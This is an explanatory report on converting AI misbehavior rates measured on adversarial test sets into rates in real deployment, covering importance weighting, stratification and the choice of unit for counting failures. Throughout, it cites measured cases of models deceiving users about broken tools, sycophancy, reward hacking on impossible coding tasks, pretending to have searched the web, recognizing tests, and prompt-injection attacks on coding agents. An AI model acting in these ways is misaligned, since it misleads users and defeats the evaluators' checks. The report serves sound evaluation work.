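# Estimating how often AI systems misbehave in real use from tests designed to provoke misbehavior

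## Why a failure rate on hard prompts is not a failure rate in use

Before releasing a language model, a company tests it for misbehavior such as deceiving users about what it has done, flattering them or giving in to their false claims (sycophancy), and gaming the check on a task instead of doing the task (reward hacking). The company usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Many of these results are failure rates, which give the percentage of test prompts that the model responded to badly.

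A model's failure rate on hard prompts is nearly always different from its chance of misbehaving in ordinary use, because evaluators pick or write many of these prompts to make a model fail. A collection of such prompts is an *adversarially selected test set*. *Deployment traffic* is the requests and tasks that a released model receives, in their natural proportions, and the *deployment rate* is the share of that traffic in which the model misbehaves. Estimating the deployment rate from a test score requires facts about traffic that the test set doesn't contain.

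*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), describes two goals that the same tests usually serve. One is to see how a model copes with situations that almost never arise. The other is to learn what kinds of misbehavior it has and how often each will occur after release. Hard prompts suit the first goal, but problems arise when people use the same score for the second.

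### Where hard prompts come from

The simplest way to get a hard prompt is to write one. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), evaluators gave the model coding tasks with an obstacle it could not remove, browsing questions with a broken browsing tool, and questions about images they had deleted. A model is deceptive if it makes something up instead of reporting the problem. Grading is easier because the evaluators know what the problem is, but the number of these problems in the test is unrelated to how often tools break for real users.

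Evaluators can also collect conversations that went wrong. OpenAI's main test set for disallowed content consists of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI calls it Production Benchmarks in its system cards, but this report will use Williams and colleagues' name for it, Challenging Prompts. Researchers outside the companies do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, mention several benchmarks built from small sets of difficult WildChat prompts. The prompts in all these sets are real requests, but difficult ones make up a larger share of the sets than of real use.

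Evaluators can also have another model search for failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an automated auditor in which an investigator model runs about 2,900 sessions based on roughly 1,450 mostly handwritten scenarios. The investigator can write the tested model's system prompt, play the user, fake tool outputs, and rewind an unproductive conversation to try a different approach. A single session may include dozens of conversations, and a separate judge model scores the outcome. Few real users who get a good answer go back and push until they get a bad one. According to an internal caveat that Anthropic published with the results, most of the flagged behaviors appeared only under adversarial prompting.

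Evaluators use hard prompts because easy tests stop showing differences between models. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its older disallowed-content set, and the company announced that it would retire the set. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new model handled 99.29% of plainly harmful requests safely, against 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. A random sample of traffic has the same weakness for rare behaviors. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no failures about nine times in ten, so evaluators will usually have nothing to study and won't be able to distinguish the model from one that misbehaves a tenth as often.

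The tests keep getting harder, so scores from different years stop being comparable. Anthropic's reward-hacking figures all rose in the Sonnet 4.5 system card because the new versions of the tests provoked hacking more aggressively. The comparison between models gave the same result as before.

### The identity behind every conversion

Sort deployment traffic into kinds of context, so that every request belongs to exactly one kind. Write $p(c)$ for the share of traffic that is of kind $c$, and $r(c)$ for the *conditional rate*, which is how often the model misbehaves given that kind of context. The deployment rate $R$ is then

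$$R = \sum_c p(c)\, r(c).$$

This is the law of total probability, and it holds however one draws the kinds. A test set has its own mix of contexts, $q(c)$, and the failure rate on it is

$$T = \sum_c q(c)\, r(c).$$

Choosing hard prompts replaces $p$ with $q$. If all goes well it leaves $r$ alone, and $r$ is what the test can measure.

Suppose an assistant makes up search results 10% of the time when its search tool is broken and 0.1% of the time otherwise, and the tool is broken in 1% of traffic. The deployment failure rate is 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.2%. A test in which the tool is broken for 90% of prompts gives a failure rate of about 9%, which is about 45 times the deployment rate. If the developer then trains the model to make up results only 1% of the time when the tool is broken, the test failure rate falls tenfold, to 0.9%. The deployment rate falls by less than half,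 to about 0.11%, because about half of the original failures came from everyday requests that the test hardly sampled.

Real conditional rates differ at least as widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hacked 53% of a set of coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible to solve. With an added instruction to report unreasonable tasks and not to hard-code answers, it hacked 20%. It hacked 2% of tasks from its training distribution. Sonnet 4.5 has no overall reward-hacking rate until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

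In the same results, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked 64% of a set of coding problems that Anthropic had chosen because earlier Claude models tended to hack them, against 54% of the training-distribution tasks. Sonnet 4.5 hacked 1%, against 2%, so the chosen problems did not provoke more hacking from the newer model. Evaluators select prompts against particular models, and the bias this introduces can shrink or vanish when they test a different model. A correction worked out on an old model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

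The assumption that $r$ is the same in testing and in use holds only if the test prompts of a given kind are typical of that kind in traffic. Suppose the kind is "requests for violent stories", and the evaluators keep only the requests that an earlier model got wrong. They then measure a conditional rate for a narrower kind, violent-story requests that earlier models get wrong, and they need to know how common those requests are in traffic. The conditional rate can also shift because a model recognizes that it is being tested.

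### What developers say about their own scores

The companies don't claim that these scores are deployment rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that in its disallowed-content results, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." GPT-5.5 Instant passed only 70.3% of the prompts on gore and 80.6% of those on sexual content. If these were deployment rates, about three in ten ordinary replies touching on gore would break the rules. OpenAI also ran the tests without the additional safeguards that surround the model in the product, so the figures would not describe what users receive even if the prompts were typical. The card gives a similar warning about factual errors, where one of the three prompt sets consists of conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning about disallowed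 content word for word.

OpenAI has not always been so clear. Its GPT-5 card introduced the Challenging Prompts as a "more challenging evaluation set with conversations representative of production data", which could lead readers to think that the conversations are typical of traffic. By the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI had changed the wording to "representative of challenging examples from production data", which claims only that they are typical of the difficult conversations in that traffic.

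In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its results show how models behave in environments "specifically designed to be difficult", that readers should not take them as directly representative of real-world misbehavior, and that it was not trying to estimate real-world likelihoods. Even the comparison between the two companies' models is uneven, because OpenAI gave Claude, unchanged, some prompts that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, likewise said that its own tests focused on difficult or high-stakes simulated situations "rather than ordinary use cases". In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic also advises using the auditor's scores mainly to compare models, since their absolute values depend on which scenarios are on the list.

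OpenAI does attempt a conversion in one test, which measures gender bias. It chose more than 600 prompts to be ten times as difficult as standard traffic, so it divides the result by ten, which gives GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.0101. Dividing by ten is better than not adjusting at all, but it assumes that one factor fits every prompt and every model.

### Deception and sycophancy, measured both ways

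The GPT-5 card can be used to check that assumption. OpenAI measured deception by gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, both on stress tests and on a large set of conversations representative of production traffic.

| Share of responses flagged as deceptive | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8× |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5× |
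| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 9.7× |
| Representative conversations | about 4.8% | about 2.1% | 2.3× |

Failure rates in the stress tests were ten to eighteen times the rate in representative conversations for o3, but four to eight times for gpt-5-thinking, so no single ratio converts stress-test rates to rates in use for both models. An evaluator who applied o3's ratio for missing images to gpt-5-thinking would have predicted a failure rate of 0.5% in representative conversations, about a quarter of what OpenAI found.

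The likely reason, as in the invented example, is that OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks of these kinds, with obstacles, broken tools and missing inputs, and had rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. Deception in real conversations also takes other forms, and some became more common. The new model more often left out citations that its instructions required, though often there was nothing relevant to cite.

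The two measurements are not perfectly comparable. For the representative conversations, OpenAI used a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, with a definition of deception that included some fairly minor cases. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 81% figure depends on how common deception was in that dataset. If deception is rarer in real traffic, a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms, and the true rates would be lower than the table shows. The representative-conversation figure for gpt-5-thinking also comes from a near-final, pre-release version of the model.

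The two methods agree much better on sycophancy, at least about the size of the improvement. On a fixed set of messages that resembled traffic and could draw out a bad response, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of replies from early trials on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI gave only the relative change for live traffic, so we can't tell from these figures whether users met sycophancy in one reply in ten or one in a thousand. It also isn't safe to assume that relative changes always carry over this well, given the deception figures and the poor record of Challenging Prompts scores in predicting which rates would rise after release.

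### Per turn, per conversation or per user

A deployment rate also needs a unit, because the same data can give several correct rates. Suppose that in one week 1,000 people hold 5,000 conversations with a model, and it writes 50,000 replies. A *grader*, a model or classifier that labels each reply as misbehavior or not, flags 100 replies, spread across 40 conversations with 25 people. The model misbehaved in 0.2% of replies, in 0.8% of conversations and toward 2.5% of users.

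A failure rate per turn can't be converted into a rate per conversation or per user by arithmetic alone, because a conversation that has gone wrong once tends to go wrong again. If failures were independent, a rate of 0.2% per turn would mean that 2% of ten-turn conversations and 9.5% of users with fifty replies each had at least one failure. The figures in the example are much lower because the failures cluster. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, the natural unit is often the session, a continuous run of work that may include hundreds of actions. The gap between units can be even wider there.

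Published tests count failures in different units. Williams and colleagues sample user turns at random and grade only the reply to each, which gives a rate per turn and so weights long conversations more than short ones. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI grades the final response in its standard tests but every assistant message in its simulated mental-health conversations, and it reports factual errors both per claim and per response. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports results for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a coding agent reads. The attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.31% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 7 of the 40 scenarios (17.5%). The relevant rate depends on whether a real attacker gets one try or 200.

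In the identity, $p(c)$ and $r(c)$ have to use the same unit. Suppose a tool breaks in 1% of conversations, each time for one turn out of ten. The tool is then broken in 0.1% of turns, so an evaluator who multiplies a per-turn conditional rate by 1% will overstate the broken tool's contribution to the deployment rate tenfold.

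## Weighting test prompts by how often their like occurs in traffic

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of test prompt is in traffic can correct for a hard test set by giving less weight to failures on the kinds it over-represents. A prompt's *importance weight* is its kind's share of traffic divided by its kind's share of the test set. If users insist on a false claim in 2% of traffic and in 60% of the test prompts, each of those prompts has a weight of 1/30, so thirty failures on them count as one. OpenAI in effect gave every prompt a weight of 0.1 when it divided its gender-bias score by ten.

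Some evaluators skip this weighting. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's average failure rate over 90 test prompts by the number of queries the model will receive to get the expected number of incidents after release. This estimate is right only if the model fails as often on real queries, on average, as it does on those 90 prompts.

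### The weighted estimate and what it needs

Write $p(x)$ for the chance that a random request from traffic is $x$, $q(x)$ for the chance that a random test prompt is $x$, and $f(x)$ for the model's chance of misbehaving on $x$. The deployment rate is

$$R = \sum_x p(x) f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x).$$

The second form only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, but it turns the deployment rate into an average over test prompts, with each result multiplied by the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. An evaluator who has graded $n$ test prompts, with $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, can therefore estimate it as

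$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i.$$

Weighting test prompts this way is called *importance sampling*, a standard tool in simulation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies it to outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

Owen (2018) proves in the lectures *Monte Carlo* that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many test sets drawn from $q$. The proof requires *overlap*, which means that every kind of context in which failures occur in traffic must have some chance of being in the test set ($q(x) > 0$). The test set can also include prompts that never occur in traffic, because each has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the estimate.

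The formula also needs the weights themselves, and often an evaluator knows only their proportions. Dividing by the total weight gets around this:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels any error factor that all the weights share. This *self-normalized* estimate has a small bias, which Elvira (2018) notes vanishes quickly as the sample grows. It also needs more overlap between the test and traffic than the plain version does. The sum of the weights has to represent all of traffic, so, as Owen points out, the test must have a chance of including every kind of request that occurs, even kinds on which the model never fails.

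### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for sycophancy on 1,000 prompts of three kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Test prompts | Share of traffic | Failures | Weight | Adds to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User presses a false claim | 600 | 2% | 180 (30%) | 0.033 | 0.6 points |
| User asks for feedback on their own work | 300 | 8% | 30 (10%) | 0.267 | 0.8 points |
| Ordinary | 100 | 90% | 1 (1%) | 9 | 0.9 points |

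The raw failure rate is 21.1% and the weighted rate is 2.3%. Over a million requests, these rates correspond to 211,000 and 23,000 failures.

The largest contribution to the weighted rate, 0.9 of the 2.3 points, comes from a single failure among the 100 ordinary prompts. If the model had handled that prompt correctly, the estimate would be 1.4%, and with two ordinary failures it would be 3.2%. If the model's true failure rate on ordinary requests is 1%, a set of 100 will contain no failures 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for one failure in 100 runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the 210 failures on the other 900 prompts gave the other two rates exactly, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.3%.

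The usual summary of this problem is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 8,122, so the effective sample size is about 123. Nearly all of it comes from the hundred ordinary prompts.

The formula is only a rough guide because, as Owen also notes, it assumes that outcomes are equally variable whatever the weight. In this example the heavily weighted prompts rarely produce failures, so their outcomes vary less than average and the formula is too pessimistic. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is about 0.9 points, the same as for a random sample of about 270 requests. If failures were concentrated in the heavily weighted prompts, the formula would be too optimistic. By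 either count, the evaluator learned less about the deployment rate from grading 1,000 responses than from a random sample of 1,000 requests, which would have had a standard error of about 0.5 points.

The evaluator could have divided the 1,000 prompts differently. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased under any division that includes at least one randomly chosen prompt from every group. Neyman allocation, the division with the smallest error, gives each group prompts in proportion to its share of the population times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, that is about 75 false-claim prompts, 195 feedback prompts and 730 ordinary ones, for a standard error of 0.4 points. To calculate this division, the evaluator would have to guess the failure rates in advance, and 75 false-claim prompts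 may be too few to study that failure well.

Owen describes a compromise called a defensive mixture, in which part of the test is a random sample of the target population. No weight can exceed 2 if that part is half of the test, or 10 if it is a tenth. Suppose the evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from traffic and the other 500 in the old proportions. The test then has about 310 false-claim prompts, 190 feedback prompts and 500 ordinary ones. The standard error falls by half, to about 0.44 points, which is slightly lower than a purely random sample would give, and the test still includes plenty of hard prompts to learn from.

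The two versions of the estimate differ when the ordinary prompts are left out. With only the 900 hard prompts, the plain estimate is 1.4%. This is the correct total for the two kinds of request the test covers, but it is too low for traffic as a whole by whatever ordinary requests contribute. The self-normalized estimate is 14%, because dividing by the total weight treats 10% of traffic as all of it. An evaluator who sees only the final percentage can't tell that the ordinary prompts are missing.

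### When the evaluator knows the selection probabilities

The safest weights come from a test set whose makers chose prompts at random with known probabilities. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, worked out the estimator for surveys. Suppose a log holds $N$ conversations and conversation $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample $S$. The estimated failure rate is

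$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A failure with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five when selected and zero otherwise, so it counts as one on average. This requires only that every selection probability $\pi_i$ is above zero and that the evaluator recorded it.

A developer could use this weighting to estimate the failure rate in real traffic from a test that oversamples risky conversations. Suppose a classifier marks 5,000 of 100,000 logged conversations as risky. The developer draws 1,000 of the risky ones, a chance of 1 in 5, and 1,000 of the remaining 95,000, a chance of 1 in 95. The new model fails on 100 of the risky conversations and 2 of the others. The raw failure rate on the test is 5.1%, but the estimate for the whole log is (100 × 5 + 2 × 95) / 100,000, or 0.69%.

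An inaccurate classifier, even one that marks conversations at random, makes the estimate vary more but doesn't bias it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that picks content for review this way and reports the same effect. When the score that guides selection goes out of date, the confidence intervals tend to widen, but the reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased.

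The selection probabilities can change during the test. *CELEUS* (2026) chooses each new item based on the results so far, but keeps every remaining item's probability above a minimum so that it could still be picked. Without this minimum, an adaptive method could stop sampling a kind of prompt that looked safe early on, and weighting could not correct for the omission.

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which uses these weights to shrink a large benchmark, adds that the guarantee holds only if the model's answer to an item doesn't depend on which other items are in the sample or on how much of the surrounding context the evaluator kept. If an evaluator samples conversations correctly but cuts off their early turns to save money, the conditional rates change, and the weights don't correct for that change.

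Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should insist on knowing how likely each conversation was to be selected for grading. They note that in deployed systems, a conversation often reaches a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention, and nobody knows how likely that was. To show the harm, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses to their own messages. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the rest, then averaged the ratings as if the sample were random. As they added labels, the 95% confidence intervals narrowed but the bias did not shrink, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often. They add that evaluators cannot check the selection, or a correction for it,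 from the labels alone.

Twofold oversampling would roughly double the apparent rate of a rare misbehavior, a small increase compared with the gaps of tenfold or more in OpenAI's deception tests of o3.

An evaluator with known probabilities can also get more precision out of the same number of labels. The trick is to predict the outcome for every conversation in the log, for example from how often earlier models failed on it, and to use the graded sample only to correct the predictions:

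$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - g_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the prediction. If the predictions are systematically too low, the second term adds back the difference. As Kawano and colleagues explain, the estimate therefore approaches the truth as labels accumulate however bad the predictions are, and good predictions make it less noisy.

### When a classifier has to supply the weights

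Most hard test sets come with no selection probabilities, because nobody can state the chance that a red-teamer would have written a given prompt. The evaluator can still estimate the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ by comparing the test prompts with a sample of traffic.

The standard method is to pool $n$ test prompts with $m$ requests from traffic and train a classifier to guess which source each came from. Near any prompt $x$, the pool should contain traffic and test prompts in the ratio $m\,p(x)$ to $n\,q(x)$. If the classifier gives a probability $s(x)$ that the prompt came from traffic, then

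$$w(x) = \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)}.$$

In the sycophancy example, a pool of 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 requests from traffic would have 100 ordinary prompts from the test and about 900 from traffic. A good classifier would give each ordinary prompt a 90% chance of coming from traffic, and dividing 0.9 by 0.1 gives the weight of 9 in the table.

When $s(x)$ is close to 1, small errors in it change the weight a lot. If the classifier gives 95% instead of 90%, the weight rises from 9 to 19, and at 99% it is 99. A classifier can be excellent at sorting prompts into two groups and still give probabilities too inaccurate for weighting.

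The method assumes what statisticians call *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs differs between two settings but the chance of each outcome given the input is the same. For a misbehavior test, this means that the model fails on a given prompt equally often in testing and in use. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed importance weighting for this situation in 2000, to fit predictive models for a population other than the one that supplied the data.

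Later work has mostly been about estimating the ratio. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains that estimating $p$ and $q$ separately and dividing is a mistake, because each is hard to estimate and the resulting ratio tends to be poor. Estimating the ratio directly is easier, but still hard when the two sets differ greatly. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports trouble learning ratios from raw inputs in every experiment, and more success after reducing each input to a few scores. Most of the mathematical guarantees also don't cover the worst cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the theory assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly, but a hard test set that barely samples ordinary requests has very large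 ratios, which the evaluator has to estimate.

Few researchers have tried this on language-model evaluations. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive a self-normalized score that reweights a benchmark to match deployment, using a feature such as subject or difficulty to define the groups. Their experiments on eight benchmarks test the method's estimates of accuracy within each group, but not whether the reweighted score matches performance in deployment.

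Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested learned weights in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, and the weights alone did badly. In one experiment, they estimated the average helpfulness rating of unguided PRISM conversations from conversations in which the researchers who built PRISM had steered users toward controversial topics. The weights also had to correct for missing ratings. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, so that the right answer was known. The table gives the average error of three estimates in this experiment and two others, one on invented data and the other on DICES, a set of conversations that people rated for harm from 1 to 4.

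| Average error | Invented data | PRISM (1–100) | DICES (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Learned weights alone | 0.48 | 25.49 | 0.17 |
| Weights plus predicted ratings | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.02 |

On both sets of real conversations, the weighted estimate was less accurate than the unweighted one. This may be partly because Guerdan and colleagues did not self-normalize the weights. If learned weights average 0.6 when they should average 1, a mean rating of 60 comes out as 36. Dividing by the total weight would correct this error, but not errors in the weights' relative sizes.

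The estimate in the last row is *doubly robust*. It has the same form as the corrected prediction for known probabilities, but uses learned weights. A model predicts the rating of every conversation in the target population, and the weighted test data correct its mistakes. Bad weights do little harm when the predictions are good, because there is little to correct, and good weights correct bad predictions. On PRISM, the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, while those for the weighted and unweighted averages never did. An evaluator of misbehavior could use this method by training a model to predict which requests will cause failures, though rarer failures would provide fewer examples for training.

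Anyone who uses learned weights should publish enough about them for readers to judge whether they worked. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026), which reweights US census data on income across age groups, is a good example. In one comparison, the largest weight was 4.7 and the effective sample size was 75% of the actual one. The paper also compares the weighted data with the target. Across 818 features, weighting cut the largest difference in averages from 0.56 standard deviations to 0.16, and the paper lists the remaining gap as a limitation. Hard prompts differ from ordinary traffic much more than one age group differs from another, so an evaluator should expect worse figures.

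### Where the weights break down

Handwritten prompts often have no counterpart in traffic. Strictly, a prompt that no user would send has a weight of zero, so including it wastes only the effort of grading it. The estimate can go wrong when evaluators use such prompts to represent ones that users do send. In the sycophancy example, suppose evaluators wrote the 600 false-claim prompts and made the imaginary users more stubborn than real ones. If real users who press a false claim cause failures 10% of the time instead of 30%, that group adds 0.2 points to the deployment rate instead of 0.6, and the total is 1.9%. The original estimate is too high, even though the group is weighted correctly, because its failure rate was measured on users more stubborn than the real ones.

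A more detailed comparison of prompts would detect the difference in stubbornness, but with enough detail a classifier can separate test prompts from traffic perfectly. It then gives every test prompt a near-zero chance of being traffic, so every weight is close to zero, and so is the plain estimate, however the model behaves. The self-normalized estimate divides one tiny number by another, so it depends on whichever prompt the classifier rated least test-like.

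Near-perfect separation is a realistic worry. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from every traditional test and about 5% of the real ones. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. These features may have little to do with whether the model misbehaves, but a classifier trained to tell tests from real use will use them anyway.

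Rebeschini notes in Oxford lecture notes that when one weight is much larger than the rest, the estimate nearly equals that single observation. Owen gives an example from project scheduling, estimating the chance that a ten-step software project would take more than 70 days. To see more long delays, Owen quadrupled the average length of every step and then reweighted. Of 10,000 simulated projects, one had 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. When Owen lengthened only the four steps that determined the finishing date and ran 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size rose to about 7,500. Changing fewer steps kept the simulated distribution closer to the original one.

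Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the three groups in the sycophancy example, the divergence is 1.8, and $e^{1.8}$ is about 6, so the evaluator needs well over six prompts. If the test set and traffic differed that much in each of ten independent respects, such as topic, length, tone and language, the divergence would be 18, and the evaluator would need tens of millions of prompts.

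The evaluator has to decide how finely to describe prompts. If prompts are sorted into three broad groups, the weights are manageable, but the test prompts in a group may be much harder than the traffic prompts in it. A more detailed description makes matched prompts more comparable but leaves hardly any test prompt with a match in traffic. Guerdan and colleagues summarized each exchange in 15 numbers, chosen to keep the information that predicted ratings. For a misbehavior test, the features worth keeping are those that affect whether the model fails, and the evaluator can usually drop those that only show where the prompt came from.

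Evaluators also limit large weights by *clipping* them, or replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it. Suppose the evaluator in the example caps weights at 3, so that ordinary prompts count for a third of what they should. Each additional ordinary failure now raises the plain estimate by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.9. But the estimate is now 1.7%, and it will stay too low on average however many prompts the evaluator adds. If the evaluator clips the weights and then self-normalizes, the estimate is 4.25%, because ordinary requests have lost weight relative to the hard ones. Since clipping the same weights can raise or lower the estimate depending on the formula, an evaluator who clips should report the limit, the formula and the result without clipping.

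### Tests built from an earlier model's failures

Gaps in the overlap between test prompts and traffic do the most damage when the test consists of prompts that an earlier model got wrong, as with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. Suppose an old model fails in 50 of 100,000 logged conversations, and those 50 become the test. The new model fails in 10 of the 50 and would also fail in 30 of the other 99,950.

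Each test conversation makes up one fiftieth of the test and one hundred-thousandth of traffic, so its weight is 0.0005. The new model's raw failure rate is 20%, and the weighted estimate is 20% × 0.0005, or 10 per 100,000. Although the weights are exactly right, this is only a quarter of the true rate of 40 per 100,000, because 30 of the 40 failures were in conversations that had no chance of selection. Self-normalizing makes the estimate much worse. All the weights are equal, so they cancel, and the estimate returns to 20%, which is 500 times the true rate.

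The test also overstates how much the new model improved. The old model failed on all 50 test conversations and the new one on 10, a drop of 80%, but the real failure rate fell only 20%, from 50 per 100,000 to 40.

A model that hasn't changed can appear to improve when it is tested on its own past failures. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one day and a bad one the next. Suppose the log has 100 conversations in which the old model has a 50% chance of failing, and it never fails in the others. It fails in about 50 of the 100, and these become the test. If an evaluator reruns the same model on all 100, it will fail in about 25 of the 50 in the test and about 25 of the 50 left out. Its failure rate in traffic is unchanged, but its failure rate on the test has dropped from 100% to about 50%. Statisticians call this regression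 to the mean. An evaluator can measure the effect by rerunning the old model on the test before comparing it with the new one.

OpenAI's figures for extremist content show that a set of old failures can reveal little about new ones. Williams and colleagues compared four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and none produced an unsafe response to the Challenging Prompts in that category. In production, their rates of unsafe responses were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. These rates are based on small counts, but any weighting of the test results would have given an estimate of zero. New kinds of misbehavior are even harder to anticipate. GPT-5.1 began using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and a collection of GPT-5's mistakes would have given evaluators no reason to look for that.

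Williams and colleagues convert Challenging Prompts scores to production rates without weights, using a curve fitted to earlier models' scores and production rates. An evaluator who wants to keep the weights must also sample from the rest of the log, which in the example is the 99,950 conversations that the old model handled well. A random sample of 1,000 of these will miss all 30 new failures about three times in four, leaving the estimate at 10 per 100,000. If the sample catches one, that failure counts for about 100 conversations and raises the estimate to 110. The evaluator would have to grade about 33,000 conversations to expect ten of the new failures. A random sample of that size from the whole log would contain about 13 failures and give a usable estimate without weights, so the original 50 prompts would hardly be needed.

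## Splitting traffic into triggering and ordinary contexts

An evaluator who can't work out a weight for every prompt can sort traffic into a few large groups, which statisticians call *strata*, and estimate how common each one is and how often the model misbehaves in it. The simplest version has two strata. *Triggering contexts* are situations that make a given misbehavior much more likely, such as a broken tool or a user pressing a false claim, and *ordinary contexts* are all the rest. If triggering contexts make up a share $t$ of traffic (the *trigger prevalence*), and the model misbehaves at rates $r_T$ and $r_O$ in the two strata, the general identity for the deployment rate reduces to

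$$R = t\,r_T + (1 - t)\,r_O.$$

Prompts within a stratum are weighted equally, so the evaluator needs to know only $t$ about traffic. This works only if the test prompts in each stratum are typical of that stratum in traffic.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives such figures for about 38,000 real conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, which made up 12% of the total, and in 15% of other conversations on average, which gives about 16% overall. Conversations with pushback therefore add about 2.8 percentage points to the overall sycophancy rate, and those without add about 7.6. Nearly three quarters of the sycophantic conversations had no pushback, even though sycophancy was twice as common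 in conversations that did.

The two parts sum to 10.4%, more than the 9% that Anthropic reports for all these conversations. Rounding explains some of the gap, and the 15% may be an average over topics that isn't weighted by their size. An evaluator who knows the overall rate should always compare it with the sum.

With several kinds of trigger, the formula becomes

$$R = \sum_k t_k\,r_k + \Big(1 - \sum_k t_k\Big)\, r_O.$$

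Anthropic's results by topic show why both the rate of misbehavior within a topic and the topic's share of traffic matter. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. But relationships came up more often and produced the most sycophantic conversations of any topic, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the 9% overall rate. Anthropic focused its training on relationship conversations.

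The strata must not overlap. If a user insists on a false claim while the search tool is down, the conversation can go in either stratum or in a third stratum for conversations with both problems, but counting it in more than one inflates the total.

### Choosing the strata

An evaluator must be able to assign a request to a stratum from the context alone, before the model answers. "Requests that tempted the model to lie" doesn't meet this requirement, because the evaluator has to see the response to know which requests belong. "Tasks the model can't do" also fails, though less obviously, because the set of tasks changes with every new model and the evaluator has to run the model on the tasks in a log to count them. A stratum that works for any model is "the request names a file that isn't in the workspace".

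*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a stratum that depends on the model. It counts only multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped, then reports the share on which at least one wrong opinion from the user changes the answer. This is a sensible way to study the causes of sycophancy, but each model has its own set of questions, and traffic doesn't show what share of users ask about things a given model reliably gets right.

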